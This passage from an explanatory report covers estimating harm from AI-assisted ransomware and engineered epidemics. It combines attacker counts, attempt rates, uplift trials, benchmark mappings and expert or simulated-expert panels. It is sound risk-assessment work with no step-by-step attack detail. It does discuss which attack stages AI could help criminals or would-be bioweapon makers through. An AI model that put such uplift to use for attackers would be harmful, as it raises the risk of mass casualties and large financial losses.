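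People may also attack because they believe AI has made success more likely. In his scenario with capable AI, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for both groups without doctorates, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million. This doubles expected deaths from those groups, before counting any increase in their chance of success. The doubling is his judgement, and one reviewer who left the rates unchanged called raising them too speculative. Because the belief could encourage attempts even if it is false, a model with strong safeguards might still lead more people to try, and news stories about AI could influence their decisions more than any test score.

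SaferAI did link these factors to test results. It used language models as simulated experts to estimate how many groups would attack, and how often, given an AI's score on BountyBench, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

| | Baseline | Best AI when the study was done | AI that solves the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

These are the most likely values, and the ranges around them are wide. In the middle column, the range is 4 to 58 groups. The number of groups is a guess based on a measured score. When SaferAI asked nine human experts about one scenario, they disagreed much more about actors, attempts and damage than about probabilities of success.

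### Developers' reports of misuse

Some AI developers publish evidence of actual use in reports on attackers they have caught using their models. In the OpenAI and Google reports that Lukošiūtė and Swanda drew on, attackers mostly used ordinary chatbots for basic tasks: writing phishing messages, researching victims, debugging code and writing simple scripts. Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues cited a report by Anthropic as evidence that AI had given attackers meaningful help in real operations.

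AI developers' reports of the misuse they catch show that a kind of misuse occurs and which tasks attackers want help with. They are much less useful for estimating how many attackers there are. If a developer catches 20 attackers one year and 60 the next, the number of attackers may have tripled, or it may have been 200 in both years, with the developer catching 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second. An attacker may also be counted more than once, by using several accounts or appearing in two developers' reports.

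Zhang points out that once a developer lets anyone download a model, it can no longer monitor how people use it. Careful or technically able attackers may prefer such models. If they do, the attackers whom developers catch are not typical.

The case reports also can't give a rate, because they don't include the total number of attackers. Sixty attackers might be most of the people who carry out a certain kind of attack or a tiny fraction of them. Even a complete count of attacks that involved AI would not measure uplift, because some of those attackers would have gone ahead without AI. To estimate uplift, an analyst needs to compare the total number of attacks, with or without AI, to the number expected if attackers had no AI.

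### Losses from a ransomware attack

SaferAI estimated the harm per successful attack by adding the ransom to the cost of recovery. The security company Sophos had found an average ransom payment of $106,000 among companies of the scenario's size. SaferAI interpreted this figure as a median, the value that half of payments exceed. The chain should use the mean, because total losses equal the number of attacks times the mean loss.

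The median and mean can differ widely. In an earlier Sophos survey of companies of this size, the median ransom demand was $330,000, but a few enormous demands raised the mean to $1.7m, about five times as much. SaferAI applied the same ratio to the median payment of $106,000 and got a mean payment of about $550,000. It assumed that 30% of victims pay, so the average over all victims is $165,000.

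Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs about $650,000 on average, which brings the total to $815,000 per success. Recovery makes up 80% of that total, so an estimate based on what criminals earn would miss most of the harm.

These figures are uncertain too. SaferAI's ranges are $50,000 to $400,000 for the ransom and $300,000 to $1.5m for recovery. Sophos asked companies about their most significant attack, which probably pushes the numbers up. More than half of the companies in its survey paid a ransom, compared with the 30% that SaferAI took from other sources. Average recovery costs across companies of all sizes also fell from $2.83m in 2024 to $1.53m in 2025, and a change that large in one year could easily hide an effect of AI.

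AI could raise the harm per successful attack by helping criminals attack larger companies or negotiate better. SaferAI also estimated this change from a benchmark score, but acknowledged that ransom size probably has little to do with the benchmark.

### Deaths from an epidemic

The mean matters even more for epidemics. Righetti gives his reviewers an example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is 1.045 million deaths (Righetti gives the figure as 1.4 million), and the worst case accounts for 1 million of them. An expert who considered only the two more likely outcomes would miss almost all of the expected harm.

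Righetti relies on natural epidemics because nobody has ever deliberately caused one on the scale he has in mind. His sources, apart from one study with a much higher figure, put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. If he also excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from the small chance of an epidemic that deadly.

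Righetti settles on 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. He uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve. That range gives a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, close to his 2.5 million. The deadliest 5% of epidemics account for about 40% of expected deaths.

This distribution gives epidemics with more than 100 million deaths a probability of about 1 in 2,000. An analyst who thought the probability was 1% would have to add roughly a million or more deaths to the average. Righetti's forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics of this size were far less likely than the history of natural ones implies. Natural epidemics are an imperfect guide because an attacker who wants to kill many people would try to avoid a mild outcome, but might have to settle for whatever is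 easiest to make.

### Putting a dollar value on deaths

An analyst has to convert deaths into dollars to compare the harm from an epidemic with the harm from ransomware, or with the cost of a safeguard. Governments do this with the "value of a statistical life", which is estimated from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75m to prevent one expected death.

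Righetti values each death at $8.75m, following US government guidance. The 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario therefore come to $105bn, which he rounds to $100bn. Economic damage, such as lost output, would add about $0.57m per death, but he leaves it out of his main result.

The choice of value is partly ethical. An American figure may be too high for deaths around the world, since it reflects what people in a rich country can pay. Scaling the value by income gives about $1.3m per death, but treats poorer people's lives as worth less. Valuing each year of life at $100,000 everywhere, and assuming that 30 years of life are lost with each death, gives $3m. Righetti marks this last method as preferred in his appendix, but uses the American figure for his main result.

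The dollar value assigned to each death can change a decision. A safeguard that cost $50bn a year and prevented all 12,000 deaths would be worth its cost at $8.75m per death ($105bn in total), but not at $3m ($36bn). The value doesn't matter when a rule is based on the number of deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, so 12,000 deaths would qualify.

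## Estimating success with and without AI from test results

AI tests are most useful for estimating the probability of success, which has to be estimated both without AI and with it. An uplift trial measures both for the tasks it covers. A benchmark scores only the model, so experts have to judge what a given score would mean for an attacker's chances.

### A trial in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked four hours a day on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to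 use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If every other factor in the chain stayed the same, AI could have done anything from cutting expected harm by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

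The trial does not show that AI made no difference, because with so few successes it could easily miss a real effect. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, in this case a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

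Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The estimated ratio is 1.42 for a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for the three core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). They used this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

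AI did not help equally with all three tasks, so an analyst should not estimate its effect on the three by cubing the 1.42, which would give 2.9. In one core task, where the models often recommended the wrong materials, slightly fewer people finished with AI than without.

In Righetti's model of epidemics, AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from about 1% to about 11%. (Righetti is also one of the trial's authors.) The trial supports a far smaller rise for the models of mid-2025. Multiplying his 1% baseline by 1.32 gives 1.3%, and multiplying it by the top of the range gives about 2.4%. However, his figure described a hypothetical AI system, and later models may come closer to it.

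### What the trial left out

The trial measured little besides laboratory skill. Participants worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from its stock, so they did not have to acquire anything or hide their work. Active Site paid them by the hour and added a bonus for finishing, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also simplified some tasks, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would face harder conditions in each of these respects, so the success rates in both groups are probably too high for a real attack. If AI helps with acquisition, secrecy or persistence, the trial's ratio does not include that help.

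Other features of the trial may have hidden some of AI's benefit. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject at home. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never gave a model an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An attacker with a year might learn to use AI more effectively, although the participants who used it most did no better at cell culture than the rest.

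All the models are also more than a year old, and two of the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the ratio is probably higher for the models of late 2026. A new trial would take months, and newer models would come out before it finished.

Trials on computers are quicker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one in which 57 novices worked on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Such a trial shows whether people can get good answers out of a model, but leaves out the manual work that held back most of Active Site's participants.

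Active Site's trial also provides a rare check on expert judgement. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The true rate was about half their prediction without AI and about a fifth of it with AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval, so they may have been roughly right about the relative effect. But they greatly underestimated how hard the tasks were, even though the tasks were well defined.

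### From a benchmark score to a probability

Trials are impossible for many attacks. Researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers to spy on a weapons maker with and without AI, and they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Benchmarks avoid both problems if experts can connect scores to an attacker's chance of success.

SaferAI first tried this on a single step of an attack. In the pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware against a very large company. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated the chance without AI at 25%.

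The benchmark was Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each comes with the time the fastest human team needed to solve it, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model. They wrote down a figure, discussed it in two groups and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

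The estimates rose from the 25% baseline to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that solves all of Cybench. If the other factors stayed the same, the second range would multiply expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6. Behind the range is a clear split between the two groups. These are the averages of the experts' revised estimates for four of the puzzles:

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
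|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malicious software has to work in a messy environment. They also thought that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups were looking at the same benchmark scores, so better scores would not settle this disagreement.

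The panel was also small. Nine experts attended, but two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left five people for the harder puzzles, three in Group A and two in Group B. Some of them felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. They also asked how well defended the company was and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. People who assume different answers to these questions will give different probabilities even if they agree about AI.

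The pilot is therefore better evidence for the method than for the 40–65% figure. Experts can connect a benchmark score to a probability, but the probability they give depends heavily on how closely they think a puzzle resembles an attack.

### Extending the method to a whole chain

Murray and colleagues then applied the method to all four factors in SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios. They looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model do the marking. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, the latter made up of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

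An estimate then takes several steps:

1. Rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. Cybench has its human solving times. BountyBench has no reliable measure, so SaferAI had an AI model rank its tasks in four different ways, combined the lists and asked a security expert to check part of the result.
2. Choose five tasks from easy to hard, each standing for a level of AI ability.
3. Link each factor to one benchmark. Factors that involve exploiting flaws in working systems go with BountyBench, and those that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools go with Cybench.
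4. Ask experts for each factor's value at each level. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
5. Bring the experts together to discuss their reasons, then collect a second round of estimates.
6. Have a computer pick one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiply them. Repeating this many times gives a range for expected harm.

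Nine security experts, of 43 whom SaferAI approached, did this for the scenario of ransomware against small companies.

Linking each factor to only one benchmark keeps the work manageable, because with five levels on each of two benchmarks, an expert would need 25 estimates per factor instead of five. But some factors fit neither benchmark. For example, several of the scenarios depend on whether a model can deceive people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. SaferAI assumed that a model good at the benchmark tasks would also have improved at deception, which is plausible but not measured by the scores.

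Another problem with the ranking is that an expert told that a model can solve the tenth-hardest task must assume it can also solve all the easier ones. Real models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so someone has to decide which level a given model has reached.

The experts' answers also varied in quality. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels for one factor, as if solving harder tasks made no difference. Experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from everyone else's. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to how far the estimate was from the rest.

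Success is even harder to estimate in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can compare their estimates with decades of recorded incidents, while biology experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends panels that include people who know biological weapons, people who work on defences against them, and people who can interpret a benchmark. Active Site's trial helps with estimating the laboratory step, but its companion survey suggests that such a panel's estimates can be far off.

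### Human and simulated experts

For the eight scenarios that the human experts did not cover, SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

To test this shortcut, the group also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the human experts had assessed. The two gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans predicted that AI would increase the total by much more, in some comparisons more than ten times as much.

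Moderate differences can produce a gap of that size because the chain multiplies them. If the simulated experts' figures for actors, attempts and harm are each half the humans', the total is an eighth as large. If their figure for each of ten attack steps is also 5% lower, the total falls by another 40%, to about a thirteenth of the humans' estimate.

For two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' figures imply that the best AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful. In explaining their figures, they mentioned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop comes from how they expressed uncertainty. SaferAI calculates a mean by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the lowest number of groups is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the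 mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI changes nothing but gives a range of 5 to 15 around the same 10, the narrower range lowers the mean to 10 and reduces expected harm by about a quarter.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. A second round of estimates did not improve their answers. They sometimes estimated that AI would have less effect at a harder level than at an easier one, which the instructions should have ruled out.

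None of this proves that the humans were right, because there is no record of the true values and the nine could all be wrong even if they agree. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating AI panels, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios were only moderately correlated with human ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records concern that nobody has properly validated such panels. It also records a strong wish to validate them, because human experts are expensive and few know both AI and the risk in question.

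Until someone does, simulated experts are most useful for estimating attack steps, where they came close to the human panel. Their estimates of actors, attempts and harm should be presented alongside human estimates. If the human panel is closer to the truth, a total that uses simulated experts for every factor, as eight of SaferAI's nine totals do, may be ten times too low.

### Where the best models stand now

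SaferAI made estimates for the best AI of October 2025, when the leading model solved 55% of Cybench, and for a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which AI can solve even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

A model has now reached that level on Cybench. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 35 of the 40 tasks in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other five because of limits in its testing setup. It no longer considers the benchmark informative about the best models. Stronger models have followed, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September.

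In *BountyBench* (2025), the best AI agents of the time found 12.5% of the flaws on their own, exploited 67.5% when told which flaw to use, and repaired 90%. SaferAI used the 12.5% as its measure of current ability. The 67.5% is arguably more relevant for an attacker who relies on flaws that others have already found, and using it would have put the AI of 2025 much closer to saturation.

Those scores are too old to show where the models of late 2026 stand. Developers have moved on to other tests, and the five cyber benchmarks and similar tests that Anthropic lists for its later model Claude Opus 5 include neither Cybench nor BountyBench. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gains like this suggest that today's models would do far better on BountyBench than those of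 2025, but an analyst using SaferAI's mapping would have to run the benchmark to find out how much better.

Once models solve everything in a benchmark, an analyst can't use it to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The two models therefore looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

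SaferAI's mapping has the same ceiling. A model that can only just solve all of BountyBench and one that is far more capable would get the same estimate of 18 ransomware groups. If the experts' other judgements are right, the estimate for the stronger model is a lower bound. The mapping was supposed to allow forecasts of future models, but its highest level on Cybench lasted only about half a year.

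The experts' estimates refer to particular tasks, so replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one requires new estimates. The alternative is to test enough models on both benchmarks to establish which scores correspond, but that works only below the old benchmark's ceiling.

Simulated networks may be a better replacement than harder puzzles, since they require a complete attack. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. From this and similar tests, it concluded that the model could, on its own, attack small company networks with weak security. Such a test is much closer to SaferAI's ransomware scenario than a puzzle is, and leaves less for experts to guess. But the simulated networks lacked many of the defensive tools that real ones have, so the success rate would not apply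 directly to real networks.

Even these tests are becoming too easy to measure what the newest models can do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed every simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute had built. The institute also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete four times out of five, measured by how long they would take a human. Its estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had very wide ranges because both models had reached the limit of the tests.

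Saturation also makes SaferAI's pilot partly testable. The experts estimated that criminals with a model that solves Cybench would succeed at one step 40% to 65% of the time, and such models now exist. But public records do not show the success rate of that step, because criminals do not report their failures. Most criminals also may not have such a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and an analyst has to use the ability of the models that attackers can get.

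### Combining trials and benchmarks

Benchmarks are quick to run but need interpretation, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining them with trials, which are slow but measure what people can do. Researchers would use past trials and the benchmark scores of the AI models in them to fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from scores. For a minor new version, a developer would run only the benchmarks. It would run another trial as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

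This would replace some expert judgement with data and show which benchmarks predict anything, but there are too few trials to do it well yet. Active Site let participants switch freely among many models, so its trial provides roughly one data point, and an uncertain one. A line fitted to a few such points would not be reliable for models much stronger than those in the trials.

### Do the tests miss what matters?

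Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that cyber tests measure the wrong thing, because an ability becomes a risk only if attackers adopt it and using it does serious damage. They say researchers can spend years on abilities that attackers ignore, such as making tiny, calculated changes to an image so that an AI system misreads it. One early paper on this technique has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no case in which criminals used it to cause harm.

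A test can also measure a skill that attackers do not need. For example, researchers have measured how convincing AI-written scam emails are. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply and they don't waste time on anyone else. A model that writes more convincing emails could hinder those scammers.

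Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate their objection with an experiment. They wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an intrusion, worded so as not to sound malicious. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Despite these results, they rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known methods for people who already had some skill but did not let attackers reach many more victims or allow complete beginners to carry out an attack. They expected accuracy to rise with better models, and warned that automating more of an attack would change their conclusion.

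SaferAI's chain addresses part of this objection. It has separate factors for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm, so a high benchmark score does not automatically mean a high risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda both took part in the pilot as experts, and Swanda co-authored the report on the nine scenarios, so they evidently thought the approach worth trying.

But neither of SaferAI's benchmarks measures cost, scale or ease of use, which all affect whether attackers adopt AI. Experts who estimate the number of attackers from a BountyBench score therefore have to supply that information themselves. Better tests could provide some of it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest reporting an AI attack's cost alongside its success rate, and comparing AI with the tools attackers already have. They cite a finding that, on tasks both could do, AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour.

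SaferAI also assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Suppose only half of the attempts in the toy case use AI, which raises success from 5% to 8%. The average success probability is then 6.5%, and the ratio is 1.3 instead of 1.6. The correction is easy, but the share of attempts that use AI has to come from evidence of actual use, and it will differ between skilled and unskilled attackers.

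So the objection holds against anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of risk. It is weaker against using the score for one factor among several, especially now that models can complete whole attacks in simulation. Even then, a test is direct evidence about only a small part of the chain:

| Factor | Test that bears on it | Link | Evidence used instead or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor pool (N) | BountyBench, in SaferAI's mapping | By judgement | Court cases, lists of victims, numbers of graduates |
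| Attempt rate (a) | BountyBench, in SaferAI's mapping | By judgement | Working time, known successes, rates of other rare crimes |
| Success (p): laboratory work | Active Site's uplift trial | Direct, for its tasks and the models of mid-2025 | Expert estimates for complete projects and newer models |
| Success (p): acquisition and secrecy in a biological attack | None of the tests above | Absent | Past plots, expert estimates |
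| Success (p): intrusion | Cybench, BountyBench, simulated networks | By judgement | Incident records, expert panels |
| Success (p): deceiving people | Cybench or BountyBench, though neither tests it | By judgement, and weak | Fraud and phishing statistics |
| Success (p): growth of an outbreak into an epidemic | None | Absent | Expert estimates |
| Harm per success (h): ransomware | A benchmark score, in SaferAI's mapping | By judgement, and weak | Surveys of ransoms and recovery costs |
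| Harm per success (h): epidemic | None | Absent | Deaths in natural epidemics |

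## Adding up over attackers of different skill

In the toy case, 100 criminal groups each had a 5% chance of success per attempt. That 5% could be an average over 10 skilled groups that succeed 41% of the time and 90 amateur groups that succeed 1% of the time. Suppose an uplift trial with amateurs finds that AI makes them five times as likely to succeed. An analyst who applied this ratio to the average would predict 50 successes a year instead of 10. But if AI doesn't help the skilled groups, the true figure is about 17, because the skilled groups still succeed 8.2 times a year and the amateurs go from 1.8 successes to 9.

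To avoid this mistake, the analyst can give each group its own factors and add up the results:

Successes per year = Σ N × a × p

Σ means adding up N × a × p over all the groups. Multiplying the sum by h gives expected harm, as long as a successful attack does the same harm whichever group carries it out. If the harm differs between groups, h goes inside the sum.

The overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, with each group weighted by its share of baseline successes. Amateurs accounted for 18% of baseline successes in the example, so the overall ratio is (0.82 × 1) + (0.18 × 5) = 1.72. A large uplift for people who cause little of the harm today may therefore change the total less than a small uplift for people who cause most of it.

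### Biologists, science graduates and everyone else

Righetti estimates success separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and everyone else. The attempts in the table below come from his group sizes and attempt rates. A "success" is the release of a working virus, whether or not an epidemic follows. "With AI" means with his hypothetical system, which coaches people in the laboratory and helps them plan.

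| Group | Attempts a year | Laboratory success | Operational success | Successes a year | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, baseline | 0.045 | 20% | 67% | 0.0060 | 74% |
| Science graduates, baseline | 0.6 | 1% | 26% | 0.0016 | 19% |
| Everyone else, baseline | 2 | 0.1% | 26% | 0.0005 | 6% |
| Biologists, with AI | 0.045 | 40% | 67% | 0.0121 | 21% |
| Science graduates, with AI | 1.2 | 11% | 26% | 0.0343 | 60% |
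| Everyone else, with AI | 4 | 1% | 26% | 0.0104 | 18% |

At baseline, biologists make less than 2% of the attempts but account for about 74% of the successes. With AI, their successes double, but those of science graduates rise 22-fold, so biologists' share falls to 21%. Total successes rise sevenfold, from about one every 120 years to one every 18 years.

The chance of operational success stays the same within each group, even though the AI helps with planning. Righetti assumes this help is roughly offset because the novices who now get through the laboratory stage are less exceptional than the few who managed it before.

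Using a single average attacker would give very different results. Averaged over all 220 million people, the chance of laboratory success is 0.2% at baseline and the chance of operational success is 26%. Multiplying these by the 2.6 attempts a year gives 0.0013 successes a year, six times too few. The same calculation with AI gives about half the correct number, so the ratio of successes with AI to successes at baseline is 20 instead of 7. The biologists are too few to affect an average over people, but they try at least ten times as often as anyone else and are at least 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

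Counting the people who could carry out an attack is misleading for a similar reason. In Righetti's simulations, their number rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less willing to try.

A trial with science graduates could support only part of the sevenfold rise, because it would measure only their laboratory success. If that rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, total successes would rise by a factor of 2.9. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would also double biologists' laboratory success, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without doctorates twice as likely to try. Active Site's actual trial estimated a ratio of 1.32 for its core tasks. Applying that ratio to science graduates alone would raise the total by only 6%.

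### Which numbers to use

Righetti's report gives some of these values inconsistently. Its summary table contains a mistaken "caught or stopped" label. An analyst who relied on that label would use 33%, 74% and 74% for operational success and conclude that biologists account for a third of baseline successes instead of three-quarters.

For people without doctorates, the chance of operational success is 33% in the executive summary and 26% in the body, except in one passage where it is 50%. At 50%, the biologists' share of the baseline would be 60%. The chance of laboratory success for "everyone else" is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another, but the difference hardly matters because that group contributes so little to the baseline.

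A larger discrepancy affects the death toll. The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians from Righetti's simulations, but expected harm is a mean. Righetti puts the chance that a release grows into an epidemic at 20%. Multiplying the successes in the table by that chance and by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives means of about 4,100 and 28,000 deaths a year. The ratio is still about seven, but the difference doubles from 12,000 to about 24,000.

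The biologists' large share of baseline successes depends mostly on their assumed willingness to attack, the least certain number in the model. If they were no more willing than science graduates, as some of Righetti's reviewers might argue, they would account for 22% of them. The baseline total would be a third as large, and AI would multiply it by 17 instead of 7.

The ability of skilled biologists is also in dispute. Righetti cites an earlier assessment in which 12 experts put the success rate of highly skilled individuals at 55% to 75%, while his own figure is 20%. If biologists already succeeded in the laboratory 65% of the time and AI raised this to 90%, the overall ratio would be only 3.3. AI's overall proportional effect is smaller if experts are already more capable, even if it helps novices a great deal.

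### Skill as a continuous scale

People do not really come in three levels of skill. With skill as a continuous quantity s, the sum becomes an integral:

Successes per year = ∫ n(s) × a(s) × p(s) ds

Here n(s) is the density of actors at skill s, so n(s) × ds is the number of actors in a narrow skill band of width ds. The functions a(s) and p(s) give the attempt rate and success probability at skill s.

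In an invented example, skill s runs from 0 to 1 and groups become rarer as skill rises, with n(s) = 200(1 − s), which gives 100 groups in total. Each group makes two attempts a year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0 at the lowest skill to 30% at the highest, with p(s) = 0.3s². Integrating 2n(s)p(s) over skill gives 10 expected successes a year, as in the toy case. The average skill is one-third, and a group at that level succeeds in 3.3% of its attempts. Treating all 100 groups as average would give 6.7 successes a year, a third too few, because the chance of success rises faster and faster with skill.

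AI could change this curve at either end. If it raised the 75 of 100 groups below the halfway point to the halfway level, where 7.5% of attempts succeed, successes would rise from 10 to 18. If it instead doubled the success rate of the 25 groups above halfway and did nothing for the others, successes would rise to 17. The totals are nearly the same, but a trial with novices would find a large effect in the first case and none in the second.

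Nobody has measured such a curve for real attackers, so it is usually better to use three groups with rough numbers. The integral is mainly useful as a warning about the boundaries between groups. For example, "science graduates" includes some people nearly as capable as a trained biologist, and they may account for most of the group's successes.

### How long attackers keep trying

A novice who keeps trying can become more skilled. Righetti illustrates this with ten people who would work on a weapon, eight for one month and two for three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is (8 × 10%) + (2 × 50%) = 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into one month, the expected number rises to 5.

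He estimates that each doubling of the time spent would halve the number of real attackers still trying. Of those who put in at least one month, about a third would reach three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The range for a year is 2% to 30%.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. Righetti combined a survey of experts and forecasters with studies of how terrorists prepared, and checked the result against how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. In 13 past plots involving biological and other unconventional weapons, at least 23% lasted a year, well above his 8%. Arrests ended many of those plots, so some plotters might have continued longer. But records probably miss people who gave up after a few weeks, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are.

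Experts and forecasters also estimated how a science graduate's chance of success grows with effort. The rough calculation below combines their median answers with the rule and treats anyone who stops before three months as certain to fail.

| Time before stopping | Share of would-be attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
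| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | About 1% |

The total matches the 1% in Righetti's model. He calculates that people who put in a year or more account for 63% of the successes, and those who put in at least six months account for 85%.

AI therefore has to help within months to make a large difference to novices. Even if it guaranteed success to everyone who kept going for a year, the overall success rate would reach only about 8%, because so few people last that long. Reaching the 11% in Righetti's AI scenario requires some people to succeed who would otherwise have given up before then.

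His scenario may overstate the rise. It assumes a hypothetical three-month trial in which AI enables ten percentage points more of the science graduates to succeed, and he adds those ten points to the success rate of the whole group. But only a third of would-be attackers last three months. If AI adds ten points for them and nothing for those who stop earlier, overall success rises to about 4%, not 11%. The true figure could be higher if AI enables some people to succeed in less than three months, or if visible progress persuades more of them to continue. A trial that pays people to stay cannot show how many attackers would stay, so its result should be multiplied by a separate estimate of that share.

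### Helping novices and extending what experts can do

So far the sum has mostly covered the spread of existing skills to more people. AI could also enable the most skilled attackers to do things nobody can do today, but Righetti's main scenario doesn't include this.

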